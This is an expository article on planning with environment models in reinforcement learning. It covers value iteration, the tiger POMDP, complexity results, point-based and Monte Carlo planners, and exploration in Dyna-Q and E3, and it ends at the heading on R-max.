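# Why planning with learned environment models breaks down under partial observation, continuous states and limited compute

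## Exact planning and the assumptions it needs

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means using a model of an environment to decide how to act in it. The environment may be a board game, an office building or the body of a robot. The model may be an exact set of rules or a neural network that has learned from experience what usually happens next. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on agents that learn from reward, Sutton and Barto (2018) define planning broadly as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a way of acting.

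Planning is a solved problem when the model is exact, the problem is small and there is plenty of computing time. Agents that learn seldom have these conditions, but a model is still useful to them because learning by trial and error alone takes an enormous amount of experience. Murphy (2025) gives two examples in *Reinforcement Learning*. Programs without a model, such as Rainbow, play Atari video games for millions of frames, or many days at normal speed, to match what people manage in minutes. OpenAI's robot hand needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. An agent with a model can try out actions in the model instead, and how well that works depends on which of the conditions for exact planning the agent lacks.

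### States, actions, rewards and values

Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the problem as a loop. At each time step, the agent is in a *state* and picks an *action*. One step later, it receives a numerical *reward* and enters a new state. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. If knowing the earlier history would not change these probabilities, the state has the *Markov property*, and the decision problem is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

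One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back to its charger. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but it also uses charge the robot needs to collect cans later, so the action with the best immediate reward is not always the best action.

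A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action from the current state. Comparing policies requires a single score for a whole stream of rewards, usually a discounted sum. The *discount* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ to the power k. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 after one step and about 6.6 after four. In Murphy's interpretation, the agent behaves as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at every step. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward.

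### The Bellman equation and value iteration

Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal policy, which no other policy beats from any starting state. Write V(s) for the value of state s under such a policy. The Bellman optimality equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

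V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · [ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ with reward r. The bracketed term is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The sum averages this term over all possible next states and rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and the maximum picks the action with the highest average. Each state has its own equation, so n states give n equations in n unknowns, and the system has exactly one solution. An agent that has the solution can act optimally by looking one step ahead, because V(s′) already accounts for all later rewards.

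*Value iteration* finds the solution by turning the equation into an update rule:

1. Give every state a starting value, for instance zero.
2. Take a state. For each action, add up the bracket over all possible next states and rewards, weighting each by its probability and using the current values for V(s′).
3. Make the largest of these totals the new value of the state.
4. Do the same for every other state. One pass through all of them is a *sweep*.
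5. Repeat the sweeps until no value changes by more than a small threshold. Then, in each state, choose the action with the largest total.

Murphy shows that each sweep multiplies the largest error in any state's value by at most γ, so the errors shrink towards zero whatever the starting values.

### A grid of 25 cells

Sutton and Barto demonstrate the method on a five-by-five grid, where the agent moves one cell north, south, east or west. From every cell except A and B, a move off the grid leaves the agent in place with a reward of −1, and any other move has a reward of 0. Every action from A, the second cell of the top row, earns 10 and takes the agent to A′, the bottom cell of the same column. Every action from B, the fourth cell of the top row, earns 5 and takes the agent two cells down. The discount factor is 0.9.

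If every cell starts at zero and each sweep uses only the values from the previous sweep, then after one sweep A has a value of 10, B has 5, and every other cell is still at zero. After two sweeps the cells next to A are at 9, and after three the ordinary cells two moves away are at 8.1. The value of A spreads outward by one cell per sweep and reaches A′, four cells below, on the fifth. On the sixth sweep A's own value rises from 10 to 15.9, because the jump to A′ now leads to a cell with a nonzero value. On the eleventh it rises to 19.4.

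The limit follows from the best policy. An agent in A collects 10, lands in A′ and walks four cells up to A again, so it earns 10 every five steps. The discounted sum is 10 + 10 × 0.9⁵ + 10 × 0.9¹⁰ + … = 10/(1 − 0.9⁵) = 24.4. The value of A is only 8.8 for an agent that moves at random, because it tends to bump into the bottom edge after the jump. Planning also has to look past the nearest reward, as B shows. Circling through B earns 5 every three steps, for a value of 18.5, but the optimal value of B is 19.4, because the best policy takes the 5 once and then walks to A.

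Starting from zero, every value in this grid comes within 0.05 of its true value after at most 59 sweeps. With a discount of 0.99, reducing the error by the same proportion could take more than 600 sweeps. The number of sweeps grows roughly with 1/(1 − γ), so giving more weight to distant rewards takes more computing time.

### The cost of a sweep

According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), the computation in one sweep is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The number of states is squared because, for each state and action, the sum in the Bellman equation may include every state as a possible successor. For the grid, that makes 25 × 25 × 4 = 2,500 terms. But each action in the grid has only one possible outcome, so the sweep needs just one term per state and action, or 100 in total. Brute force would take far more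 computation, because the grid has 4²⁵ (about 10¹⁵) policies that assign one fixed action to each cell.

The difficulty is how fast the number of states grows. Boutilier and his co-authors use the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. Five locations, five degrees of tidiness in the lab and four yes-or-no facts (whether mail is waiting, whether someone wants coffee, and whether the robot is carrying either) give 400 states. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles that number and can quadruple the computation needed for a sweep. Thirty such facts alone give more than a billion states. Sutton and Barto put the practical limit of value iteration and related methods at millions of states.

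Backgammon lies far outside that range. The rules are exact and both players see the whole board, but the game has about 10²⁰ positions. At a million updates a second, a single sweep would take 10¹⁴ seconds, or about three million years. (Sutton and Barto's figure of "over a thousand years" is a loose lower bound.) Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon nevertheless reached grandmaster level, using approximate values learned by playing against itself and a search of only a few moves ahead. Sutton and Barto remark that it may well choose badly in a large fraction of all positions. Those errors have little effect on its results if the positions never arise in games against experts.

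### Three assumptions

Exact planning assumes that the agent knows the dynamics, can list the states and actions, and has unlimited compute. Value iteration needs a list of states because it keeps a table with one entry per state and visits every entry. Sutton and Barto also assume known dynamics and sufficient computation, but they list the Markov property instead of listable states.

Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. The state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. An agent can always meet this requirement by adding more to its state, if necessary its entire history of observations and actions. But histories grow without end, so an agent that uses them can no longer list all its states in a table, as exact planning requires. Some problems satisfy the Markov property but still have states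 that can't be listed. A running robot's exact joint angles and velocities may predict its next instant as well as any longer record would, but they vary continuously, so no table can have a row for each combination. A faster computer does not help with that, whereas backgammon has a finite number of positions, so a fast enough computer could plan exactly.

When the current state is hidden, planning over a finite set of states becomes planning over a continuous one. The office robot cannot tell whether mail has arrived unless it is in the mailroom, and even there its sensors sometimes miss the mail. This is *partial observation*: what the agent observes does not fully reveal the current state. The agent must then plan with a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible current states given everything it has observed and done, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each observation.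 Beliefs have the Markov property, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. With only two possible states, the belief is the probability of one of them, which can be any number between 0 and 1. With 400 states, a belief takes 399 numbers to write down.

Simple value iteration has no finite list of states to sweep through here, even if the agent knows the dynamics exactly. Boutilier and colleagues describe special techniques for handling beliefs as practical only for very small problems. Over a fixed number of steps, the difficulty of finding the best policy grows exponentially in the worst case. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can find it in every case.

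### Planning with a learned model

An agent that does not know the dynamics can learn a model of them. Sutton and Barto define a model as anything an agent can use to predict the results of its actions. A model does not have to list the probability of every outcome. For the sum of a dozen dice, it could list the probability of each total, or it could be a program that simulates rolling twelve dice and adds them up. Value iteration needs the full list of probabilities, but many other planning methods can use the program.

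Researchers often call a learned model a *world model*, but they disagree on what the term covers. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes uses ranging from video generation to robotics and proposes defining the term as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, built with finite computing resources. In the simplest sense, a world model is a learned model that predicts how the environment responds to actions. Many world models first compress an observation, such as a camera image, into a vector of numbers, the *latent state*, and then predict how that vector changes. (Some authors, including the Shanghai team, also use "latent state" for the true state of the environment, which the agent cannot see.) The vector is not guaranteed to keep all the information that matters for the future.

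A *rollout* is a sequence of imagined future states, produced by repeatedly feeding a model's prediction back in as its next input. The word comes from backgammon, where analysts judged a position by "rolling out" the dice to the end of the game many times. The *planning horizon* is the number of future steps the planner imagines before scoring a plan. In the 25-cell grid, an agent that starts in A′ needs five actions to collect the 10, four to move up and one to leave A. With a horizon of four, every plan that avoids the edges scores zero, so the scores don't favor going up. A longer horizon would fix this, but the work of an exhaustive search multiplies with every added step. The alternative is to add an estimate of the last imagined state's value, and if the values are exact, a horizon of one step is enough.

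*Model predictive control*, or MPC, makes a short plan, carries out only the first part, and then plans again from what the agent observes next. To find each plan, it searches for a sequence of actions that scores well in the model, often by sampling many sequences and refining the best. Replanning corrects many mistakes, but Murphy gives an example of one that it cannot correct. Going down always earns 20. Going up leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one, a second move up earns 30 and a move down earns nothing; in the other, these rewards are swapped. An agent that goes up, observes its state and then chooses can always earn 30. A planner that must fix both moves in advance expects only 15 from going up, so it goes down, and by the time it replans it can no longer earn the 30.

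MPC uses the model to plan at the moment of decision. The other main use of a model is to train a policy on imagined experience, so that the agent can later act without search. In Murphy's comparison, planning at the moment of decision is slow because the search starts afresh at every step, but it fits each choice to the current situation, and the agent can use the same model for a new goal as soon as someone supplies a new reward. A policy trained in advance acts quickly but may face situations its training did not cover.

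Sutton and Barto show how imagined experience can speed up learning in a maze with 47 states and a reward at the exit. Their agent, Dyna-Q, records what followed each action it has tried. After every real step, it replays randomly chosen records and learns from them as if they had just happened. Without replay, the agent needed about 25 trips through the maze to find a near-optimal route. It needed about five trips with five replayed steps per real step, and three with fifty. The maze is an easy test because every record in the model is correct. When a model is wrong, planning tends to produce a worse policy. If the model is too optimistic, the agent often discovers the error by pursuing a reward that is not there, but only if it keeps acting in the real environment.

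Eight cases from the research literature violate the assumptions of exact planning in different combinations. Every real experiment has limited compute, so the table marks the assumption of unlimited compute as violated only where the limit is a main part of the difficulty.

| Case | Assumptions dropped |
|---|---|
| The tiger problem, with a tiger behind one of two doors | Listable states (the agent plans over beliefs) |
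| A corridor with one distant reward | Known dynamics |
| Simulated running robots | Known dynamics; listable states and actions |
| MuZero, a game-playing program that searches in a learned model | Known dynamics; unlimited compute |
| Mazes, and obstacles that block the view | Known dynamics; listable states |
| Policies trained inside learned models, from Doom to Minecraft | All three |
| Robot-arm tasks with distant goals | All three |
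| A block-pushing task | All three |

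## Hidden states with known dynamics in the tiger problem

An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open either door or listen first. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use this problem to study planning with a hidden state. The problem is otherwise simple, with two states (tiger on the left, tiger on the right) and three actions. The agent knows all the rules but not where the tiger is.

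The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the door with the reward behind it, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and the agent hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem starts over with the tiger behind a random door.

### Updating the belief

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is an MDP with two additions: a list of possible observations, and the probability O(o | s′, a) of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent keeps a belief b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). After it takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

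b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over all states s gives the predicted probability of s′ before the observation. Multiplying by O(o | s′, a) gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

At the start, the agent gives each side a probability of 0.5. If it listens and hears a growl on the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second growl on the left raises the belief to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97, and the expected reward to about +6.7. An agent that acted only on the most likely state would open the right-hand door after one growl and lose 6.5 on average.

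Each growl on the left multiplies the odds of a tiger on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each growl on the right divides them by the same number. A left growl and a right growl therefore cancel out. The belief depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than from the other.

| Lead of one side, in growls | Belief that the tiger is on that side | Expected reward for opening the other door |
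|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

With discounted rewards and no final step, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other. Waiting for a lead of three would be safer, but the extra listening delays the next reward. With a lead of two, the agent listens 2.7 times per door on average and earns a net reward of 4.0 per door, or 1.08 per step. With a lead of three, it listens 4.2 times and earns 5.2 per door, but only 0.98 per step. If listening were right only 65% of the time, the agent would have to wait for a lead of five.

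### Why the value is a maximum of linear functions

Value iteration can't update infinitely many beliefs one by one, but exact planning is still possible for a fixed number of steps because the optimal value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief.

Suppose the agent has one step left, and let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door is worth 10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100. Opening the left door is worth 10 − 110b, and listening is worth −1 whatever the belief. Each is a straight line in b, and the value of the belief is the height of the highest line at that b. Listening is best when b is between 0.1 and 0.9, and opening a door is best outside that range.

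The heights of a plan's line at b = 1 and b = 0 determine the whole line. These heights are the plan's values when the tiger is on the left and on the right, respectively. The list of a plan's values, one for each state, is its *alpha vector*. For opening the right door, the alpha vector is (10, −100).

With two steps left, a plan consists of an action now and a choice of next action for each possible observation. One such plan is to listen, then open the right door after a growl on the left but listen again after a growl on the right. Without discounting, its values are:

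- tiger on the left: −1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35
- tiger on the right: −1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85

This is another straight line, and it beats listening twice (worth −2) once b is above 0.61. Of the 27 two-step plans, only five are needed to get the best value at every belief, and all five start with listening. An agent that opened a door straight away would face a new tiger with one step left and no information, so it would do better to listen first and then open.

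The same reasoning works for any number of steps and states. A plan that specifies what to do after every observation has a fixed value in each state, and its value at a belief is the average of those values weighted by the belief. The agent picks the best plan for its belief, so

V(b) = max over α of Σ α(s) b(s)

where the maximum is over all the plans' alpha vectors and the sum is over states. Edward Sondik proved this in 1971. With two states the graph of V is a chain of line segments, and with three it is a bowl made of flat pieces. It tends to be lowest in the middle, where the agent is most uncertain. The difference in height between the middle and the edges puts a price on information. It is worth paying 1 to listen if the growl is likely enough to move the belief to where a much better plan is available.

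### How the number of plans grows

To build a plan for t steps, a planner chooses one of |A| first actions and then, for each of the |O| possible observations, one of the plans for t − 1 steps. If there are N plans for t − 1 steps, there are |A| × N^|O| plans for t steps. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so the number of plans is 3 for one step, 3 × 3² = 27 for two, 3 × 27² = 2,187 for three, 3 × 2,187² = 14,348,907 for four and about 6 × 10¹⁴ for five.

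Most of these plans are useless, because for every belief some other plan is at least as good. An exact planner can detect them with linear programming and remove them before building longer plans. Keeping only the five useful two-step plans leaves 3 × 5² = 75 candidates for three steps instead of 2,187. In the discounted tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the structure of the solution stopped changing at 56 steps. They could then replace the calculation with a small diagram based on counting growls.

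Pruning doesn't make exact planning practical for larger problems. The witness algorithm, an exact method, became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Tracking the belief is much easier. According to Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, robots can update beliefs over a million states in real time, while computing the best policy exactly seems infeasible beyond a few dozen states.

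Pineau's group distinguishes two reasons for this. The *curse of history* is that the number of possible histories of actions and observations grows exponentially with the planning horizon. The tiger problem has only two states, but its six combinations of action and observation per step make about 60 million histories after ten steps. The *curse of dimensionality* is that covering the space of beliefs with a grid soon becomes impossible as the number of states grows. If a planner rounds probabilities to multiples of 0.1, two states give 11 grid points. The 400 states of the coffee-fetching office robot give about 3 × 10¹⁹, and even that grid can't represent a belief spread over more than ten states.

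### Hardness results

A cleverer exact algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for a POMDP over a fixed number of steps is *PSPACE-hard*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in this class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for planning in POMDPs would therefore give one for every problem in PSPACE, including every problem in NP and the question of who wins Hex from a given position on a board of any size. Complexity theorists widely believe that no such algorithm exists.

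The 1987 theorem left open whether a nearly optimal policy might be easy to find. Later work, including a 2001 paper by Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, extended the hardness to approximate planning. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) review these results in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* and note that even getting within a fixed margin of the best value is PSPACE-hard. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, some POMDPs also have no near-optimal policy with a reasonably short description. Restricting the search to policies that react only to the latest observation doesn't help, because finding the best of those is NP-hard, and it may be much worse than a policy with memory.

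These worst-case results concern families of problems that grow without limit, and they don't imply that the tiger problem itself is hard. In the simpler of the two 1987 constructions, which establishes NP-hardness, the agent gets no information about the hidden state. Practical planning methods rely on the assumption that real problems are easier than these worst cases.

### Planning for a sample of beliefs

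Point-based methods give up on planning for every belief. They choose a finite set of beliefs and keep only one alpha vector for each. To update the vector for a belief b, the planner does the following:

1. For each action and each observation, work out which existing vector has the highest value at the belief that would follow.
2. For each action, combine these vectors and the immediate reward into one new vector.
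3. Keep the new vector with the highest value at b, and discard the rest.

An exact update combines the old vectors in every possible way. The point-based update makes only the combinations that are best at the chosen beliefs, so there are never more vectors than chosen beliefs, and each update takes polynomial time. Each vector is a linear function over all beliefs, so it also estimates the value of beliefs between the chosen ones.

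How good the result is depends on which beliefs the planner chooses. Pineau and colleagues prove that the error in the value is at most

(R_max − R_min) · δ / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards, γ is the discount, and δ is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest chosen one. (The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities.) In the tiger problem with a discount of 0.95, a guaranteed error of at most 1 requires δ to be at most 1/44,000. That would take about 44,000 evenly spaced beliefs.

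But the agent can't reach most of those beliefs. Starting from 0.5, its belief depends only on how many more growls it has heard from one side than the other, so the reachable beliefs are separate points that cluster near 0 and 1. The bound also holds if only reachable beliefs count, and then 15 points are enough, from a lead of seven on one side to a lead of seven on the other. An agent that follows the best policy never goes beyond a lead of two, so in practice five points are enough.

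Point-based value iteration, which Pineau's group developed, therefore simulates actions and observations from the starting belief and adds the resulting beliefs that are expected to reduce the error most. Choosing beliefs at random worked reasonably well in problems with fewer than about 20 states but poorly in those with more than 100. On three standard maze problems with at most 92 states, the algorithm found good policies in seconds, while an exact method completed only a few rounds in a reasonable time. The group also applied the algorithm to a game of tag with 870 states, in which a robot must find and catch a moving person.

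In the mazes it also beat QMDP, a very fast method that takes the current uncertainty into account but assumes that the state will be visible from the next step on. QMDP therefore gives no value to gathering information. It handles the original tiger problem well only because listening has the smallest penalty of any action. If the agent could also do nothing without penalty, QMDP would choose that at a belief of 0.5, and because the belief would then stay the same, it would keep doing nothing forever.

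### Planning with sampled states

For very large problems, even one exact belief update may take too long. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) replaces the belief with a collection of sampled states. Its algorithm, POMCP, can work without the probabilities themselves because it needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward.

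Suppose the agent has 1,000 samples, half with the tiger on the left and half with it on the right, and it hears a growl on the left. It runs the simulator on each sample and keeps those that also produce a growl on the left. On average, 425 of these have the tiger on the left and 75 have it on the right, so the share with the tiger on the left is 85%, as Bayes' rule requires. POMCP keeps drawing samples this way until it has a full set again.

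To choose an action, POMCP builds a search tree in which each node is a possible history of future actions and observations. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had already been successful in Go, where the whole board is visible. Each simulation begins by drawing one state from the current samples. Inside the tree, POMCP picks the action a with the highest value of

V(ha) + c · √(log N(h) / N(ha))

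where V(ha) is the average result of earlier simulations that took action a after history h, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The second term favors actions that POMCP has rarely tried. When the simulation leaves the tree, it continues with a simple policy, such as random actions, and POMCP adds one new node. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average. The simulated states that POMCP has stored at the node for the real action and observation then serve as the new belief.

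This approach uses sampling to address both curses. The planner never stores a full belief, and it uses most of its simulations to explore promising histories. Silver and Veness report strong play in a version of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a partially observable version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶.

POMCP's estimated values provably converge to the optimal ones if the starting belief is correct and the number of simulations grows without limit. This doesn't guarantee a good answer within a practical amount of time, and given the hardness results, no such guarantee could hold for every POMDP. The samples can also lose variety. If none of them has the tiger where it really is, no growl can restore that possibility, so POMCP adds some artificial noise to the samples. A simulated observation also has to match the real one exactly, which happens often with two kinds of growl but almost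 never with camera images.

### When observations are informative enough

A different way out is to identify a class of problems for which fast planning is provably possible. Golowich and colleagues do this by requiring every observation to carry some information. A POMDP is *γ-observable* (this γ has nothing to do with the discount) if any two beliefs b and b′ satisfy

‖Kb − Kb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

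Here Kb is the distribution of observations when the state has distribution b, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. The condition requires different beliefs about the state to lead to different predictions about what the agent will observe. For a growl in the tiger problem, γ is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. The condition does not restrict how the state changes, which is convenient because an engineer can often add a better sensor but can rarely change the dynamics.

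For such problems, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best value in time

H · (OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

where S, A and O are the numbers of states, actions and observations, H is the number of steps and C is a constant. This is *quasipolynomial* time: the exponent grows, but only like a logarithm. For a problem of size n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

The proof shows that old information soon stops mattering. Suppose an agent replaces its belief from t steps ago with a uniform one and updates it with the observations since then. The expected distance between its belief and the correct one is at most S(1 − γ⁴)^t, which shrinks exponentially in t. The planner therefore needs only a short window of recent actions and observations. Even these problems cannot be solved in polynomial time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, a widely held conjecture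 about how long it takes to solve logical satisfiability problems.

Observability is a hard condition to satisfy. It fails if there are fewer observations than states. It also fails in the full tiger problem, because what the agent hears after opening a door is unrelated to the new tiger's location. The office robot's problem isn't observable either, because the robot learns nothing outside the mailroom about whether mail has arrived.

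Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) replaced observability with a weaker condition in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. A *decoder* is a rule, possibly randomized, that guesses the current state from the latest observation alone. A POMDP is *ρ-decodable* if, at every step, some decoder is right with probability at least ρ whatever the state is. This means that Σ_y K(y | s) D(s | y) ≥ ρ for every state s, where K(y | s) is the probability of observing y in state s and D(s | y) is the probability that the decoder guesses s after observing y.

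A growl is 0.85-decodable. After opening a door, the agent can guess the new tiger's position at random and be right half the time, so the tiger problem as a whole is 0.5-decodable. The office robot's problem is also 0.5-decodable if mail is the only thing the robot can't see. Every γ-observable problem is at least γ²/9-decodable, so the new condition covers every problem the old one did. It is also easier to check, because finding the best ρ takes polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

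The theorem of Dobson and colleagues gives a policy within ε of the best value in time at most

poly(input size) · (C₁AOSH/ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε)/ρ)

with constants C₁, C₂ and C₃. For any fixed ρ, this is again quasipolynomial.

The idea behind the proof is to treat some of the decoder's guesses as moments when the state is revealed. Imagine that a hidden coin comes up heads with probability ρ/2 at each step, and that the decoder's guess is certain to be right whenever it does. If the agent knew when the last heads came up, it could ignore everything earlier. It would start from the state that the decoder guessed then and apply Bayes' rule to the few steps since. The agent can't see the coin, but over a window of L ≈ (2/ρ) · log(4H²/ε) steps, at least one heads is almost certain. So it keeps a probability for each of the L possible times of the last heads. Its belief is then a weighted average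 of at most L beliefs, each of which it can compute from the last L steps. Anything older affects only the weights. Rounding the weights to a grid leaves a finite number of cases, and the planner can work backward through them from the last step. (OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a special case, which the mathematicians then generalized and simplified.)

Unlike the earlier proof, this one doesn't require the agent's belief to forget the distant past. Dobson's team constructs a problem that shows the difference. The states form two groups, and the system never moves between them. Half of the observations narrow the state down to two candidates, one from each group, and the other half give a very faint hint about the group. A decoder can therefore be right at least a quarter of the time. But working out the group takes a number of steps proportional to the number of states,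 so a short window of recent observations would lose important information that the L weights preserve.

Neither theorem leads to a practical planner yet. For the tiger problem with 100 steps, rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and an allowed error of 1 in the total, the new proof uses a window of 43 steps. Its bound on the number of cases is above 10⁴⁶, even though an agent can handle this problem well by counting growls. The guarantee also weakens quickly as more of the state becomes invisible. If an observation gives no information about k yes-or-no facts, the decoder has to guess them all, so ρ is at most 1/2^k. With 20 such facts, ρ is below one in a million, and 1/ρ appears in the exponent.

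### What a learning agent lacks

All of these methods need the rules of the problem in some form. The point-based planner and the two quasipolynomial algorithms need a complete list of states and the exact probabilities of every transition and observation. POMCP doesn't need the probabilities, but it does need an accurate simulator that it can start from any state it chooses. This isn't possible in the real world, where nobody can put the tiger behind a chosen door to see what happens.

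An agent that has to learn the rules can't count how often one state follows another, because it never sees the states. Planning also remains difficult after learning, since even an agent that has learned the rules perfectly still has to solve the POMDP. Golowich and colleagues point out that theoretical work on learning in POMDPs usually avoids this difficulty by assuming access to an *oracle*, a hypothetical subroutine that returns the best plan for any model. Practical agents often train a neural network to summarize the history instead, with no guarantee that the summary contains everything a correct belief would.

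Errors in the rules also make the belief wrong. Suppose the agent's model assumes that listening is right 85% of the time, but the true figure is 65%. After two growls on the left, the agent computes a belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left and an expected gain of 6.7 from opening the right door. The correct belief is 0.78, and opening the door loses 14.7 on average. The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly and chosen the best action according to its model, so more computing time would not help.

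## Unknown dynamics in a corridor with one distant reward

In a corridor of n states in a row, the agent always sees which state it is in but doesn't know what its actions do, whereas in the tiger problem it knows all the rules but the state is hidden. In each state of the corridor, the agent can press one of two buttons. One moves it forward a state and the other sends it back to the start, and which button does which varies from state to state. The only reward is 1, earned by moving forward from the last state, which also returns the agent to the start.

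An agent that presses buttons at random needs n correct presses in a row. It must first get n − 1 in a row, then press once more, with an even chance of having to start over. The average number of presses is therefore E(n) = 2E(n − 1) + 2, which gives E(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. For 20 states, that is 2,097,150 presses, and each additional state roughly doubles the number. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* compares this structure to a key and lock. It proves that agents that usually take the action that looks best, and sometimes a random one, can need on the order of Aˢ random tries, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states.

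An agent that records what each button did can do much better by planning a route to a button it hasn't tried. There are 2n buttons, each at most n presses away, so the agent tries them all within 2n² presses, or 800 for 20 states. It finds the reward within 230 presses. Each failed walk ends with a return button the agent hadn't pressed before, and a walk that fails in state k takes k presses, so the 20 possible failures take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 presses. The successful walk takes 20 more.

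### Why a planner doesn't look for what its model lacks

The agent that needs 230 presses looks for untried buttons. An agent that plans only for reward and trusts its current model may never find the end of the corridor. Suppose the return button in the first state gives a reward of 0.01, and the agent happens to press it first. If the model predicts no reward from untried buttons, the best plan under that model is to press the return button forever. More presses of that button don't help, because each result matches the model's prediction.

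Real experience tends to correct a model that is too optimistic, but an agent whose model is too pessimistic has no reason to check it. Sutton demonstrated this with changing mazes in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. He used Dyna, his general design for agents that alternate between learning from real steps and from steps simulated with a learned model. Dyna-Q, the maze agent that replays its own records, is one example.

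In one experiment, Sutton blocked a short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Dyna-Q's model still had the short path open, but the agent found the new path after about 800 steps. In another, Sutton let the agents learn a long path for 3,000 steps, then opened a shortcut without closing the old path. Dyna-Q never found the shortcut, because its model still had a wall there and the old path still led to the goal.

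A version called Dyna-Q+ did find the shortcut. It adds an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward that the agent gives itself for trying things it is unsure about. The bonus for an action is κ√m, where m is the number of time steps since the agent last tried that action in that state and κ is a small constant. Dyna-Q+ also simulates actions the agent has never taken. Planning can then carry the bonus back along the route that leads to them, so an untried action on the far side of the maze can influence what the agent does now.

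Before the shortcut opened, Dyna-Q+ earned reward at a slightly lower rate than Dyna-Q because its bonus made it keep rechecking actions whose results hadn't changed. In a maze that never changes, Dyna-Q would eventually do better. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a bonus changes the reward function, so a bonus that never fades can make the final policy suboptimal.

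### Known and unknown states in E3

Sutton's experiments don't show how long exploration might take in an arbitrary MDP. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gave the first guarantee that it takes a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. Their algorithm is called Explicit Explore or Exploit, or E3, and it works as follows:

1. In a state it doesn't know yet, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there.
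2. When it has tried every action in a state often enough to estimate the probabilities accurately, it marks the state as *known*.
3. On reaching a known state, it builds a small MDP from the known states alone. Every transition to any other state leads instead to a single extra state with no way out.
4. It uses value iteration to compute two plans for the next T steps. The exploitation plan maximizes reward, with nothing to be earned in the extra state. The exploration plan ignores ordinary rewards and tries to reach the extra state.
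5. If the exploitation plan comes close to the best possible return, the agent follows it. Otherwise it follows the exploration plan.

(The basic algorithm takes the best possible return as an input, but Kearns and Singh also show how to do without it.)

The proof relies on at least one of these plans being good. Suppose the best policy in the real environment earns 10 on average over T steps, no run of T steps can earn more than 100, and the agent is willing to lose 1. If no plan that stays among the known states earns 9, then the best policy must earn at least 1 of its 10 on runs that leave them. Since no run earns more than 100, these runs have a total probability of at least 1%. So some plan leaves the known states at least 1% of the time, and the agent can find it without knowing anything about the states outside. In general, for an acceptable loss α and a maximum return G, the probability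 of leaving is at least α/G.

Each attempt thus either earns nearly the best return or has a reasonable chance of producing new data. Exploration can't continue forever, because there are finitely many states and each becomes known after a limited number of visits. In the corridor, once the first five states are known, the exploitation plan earns nothing and the exploration plan reaches the sixth state in five presses.

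### Optimistic rewards in R-max

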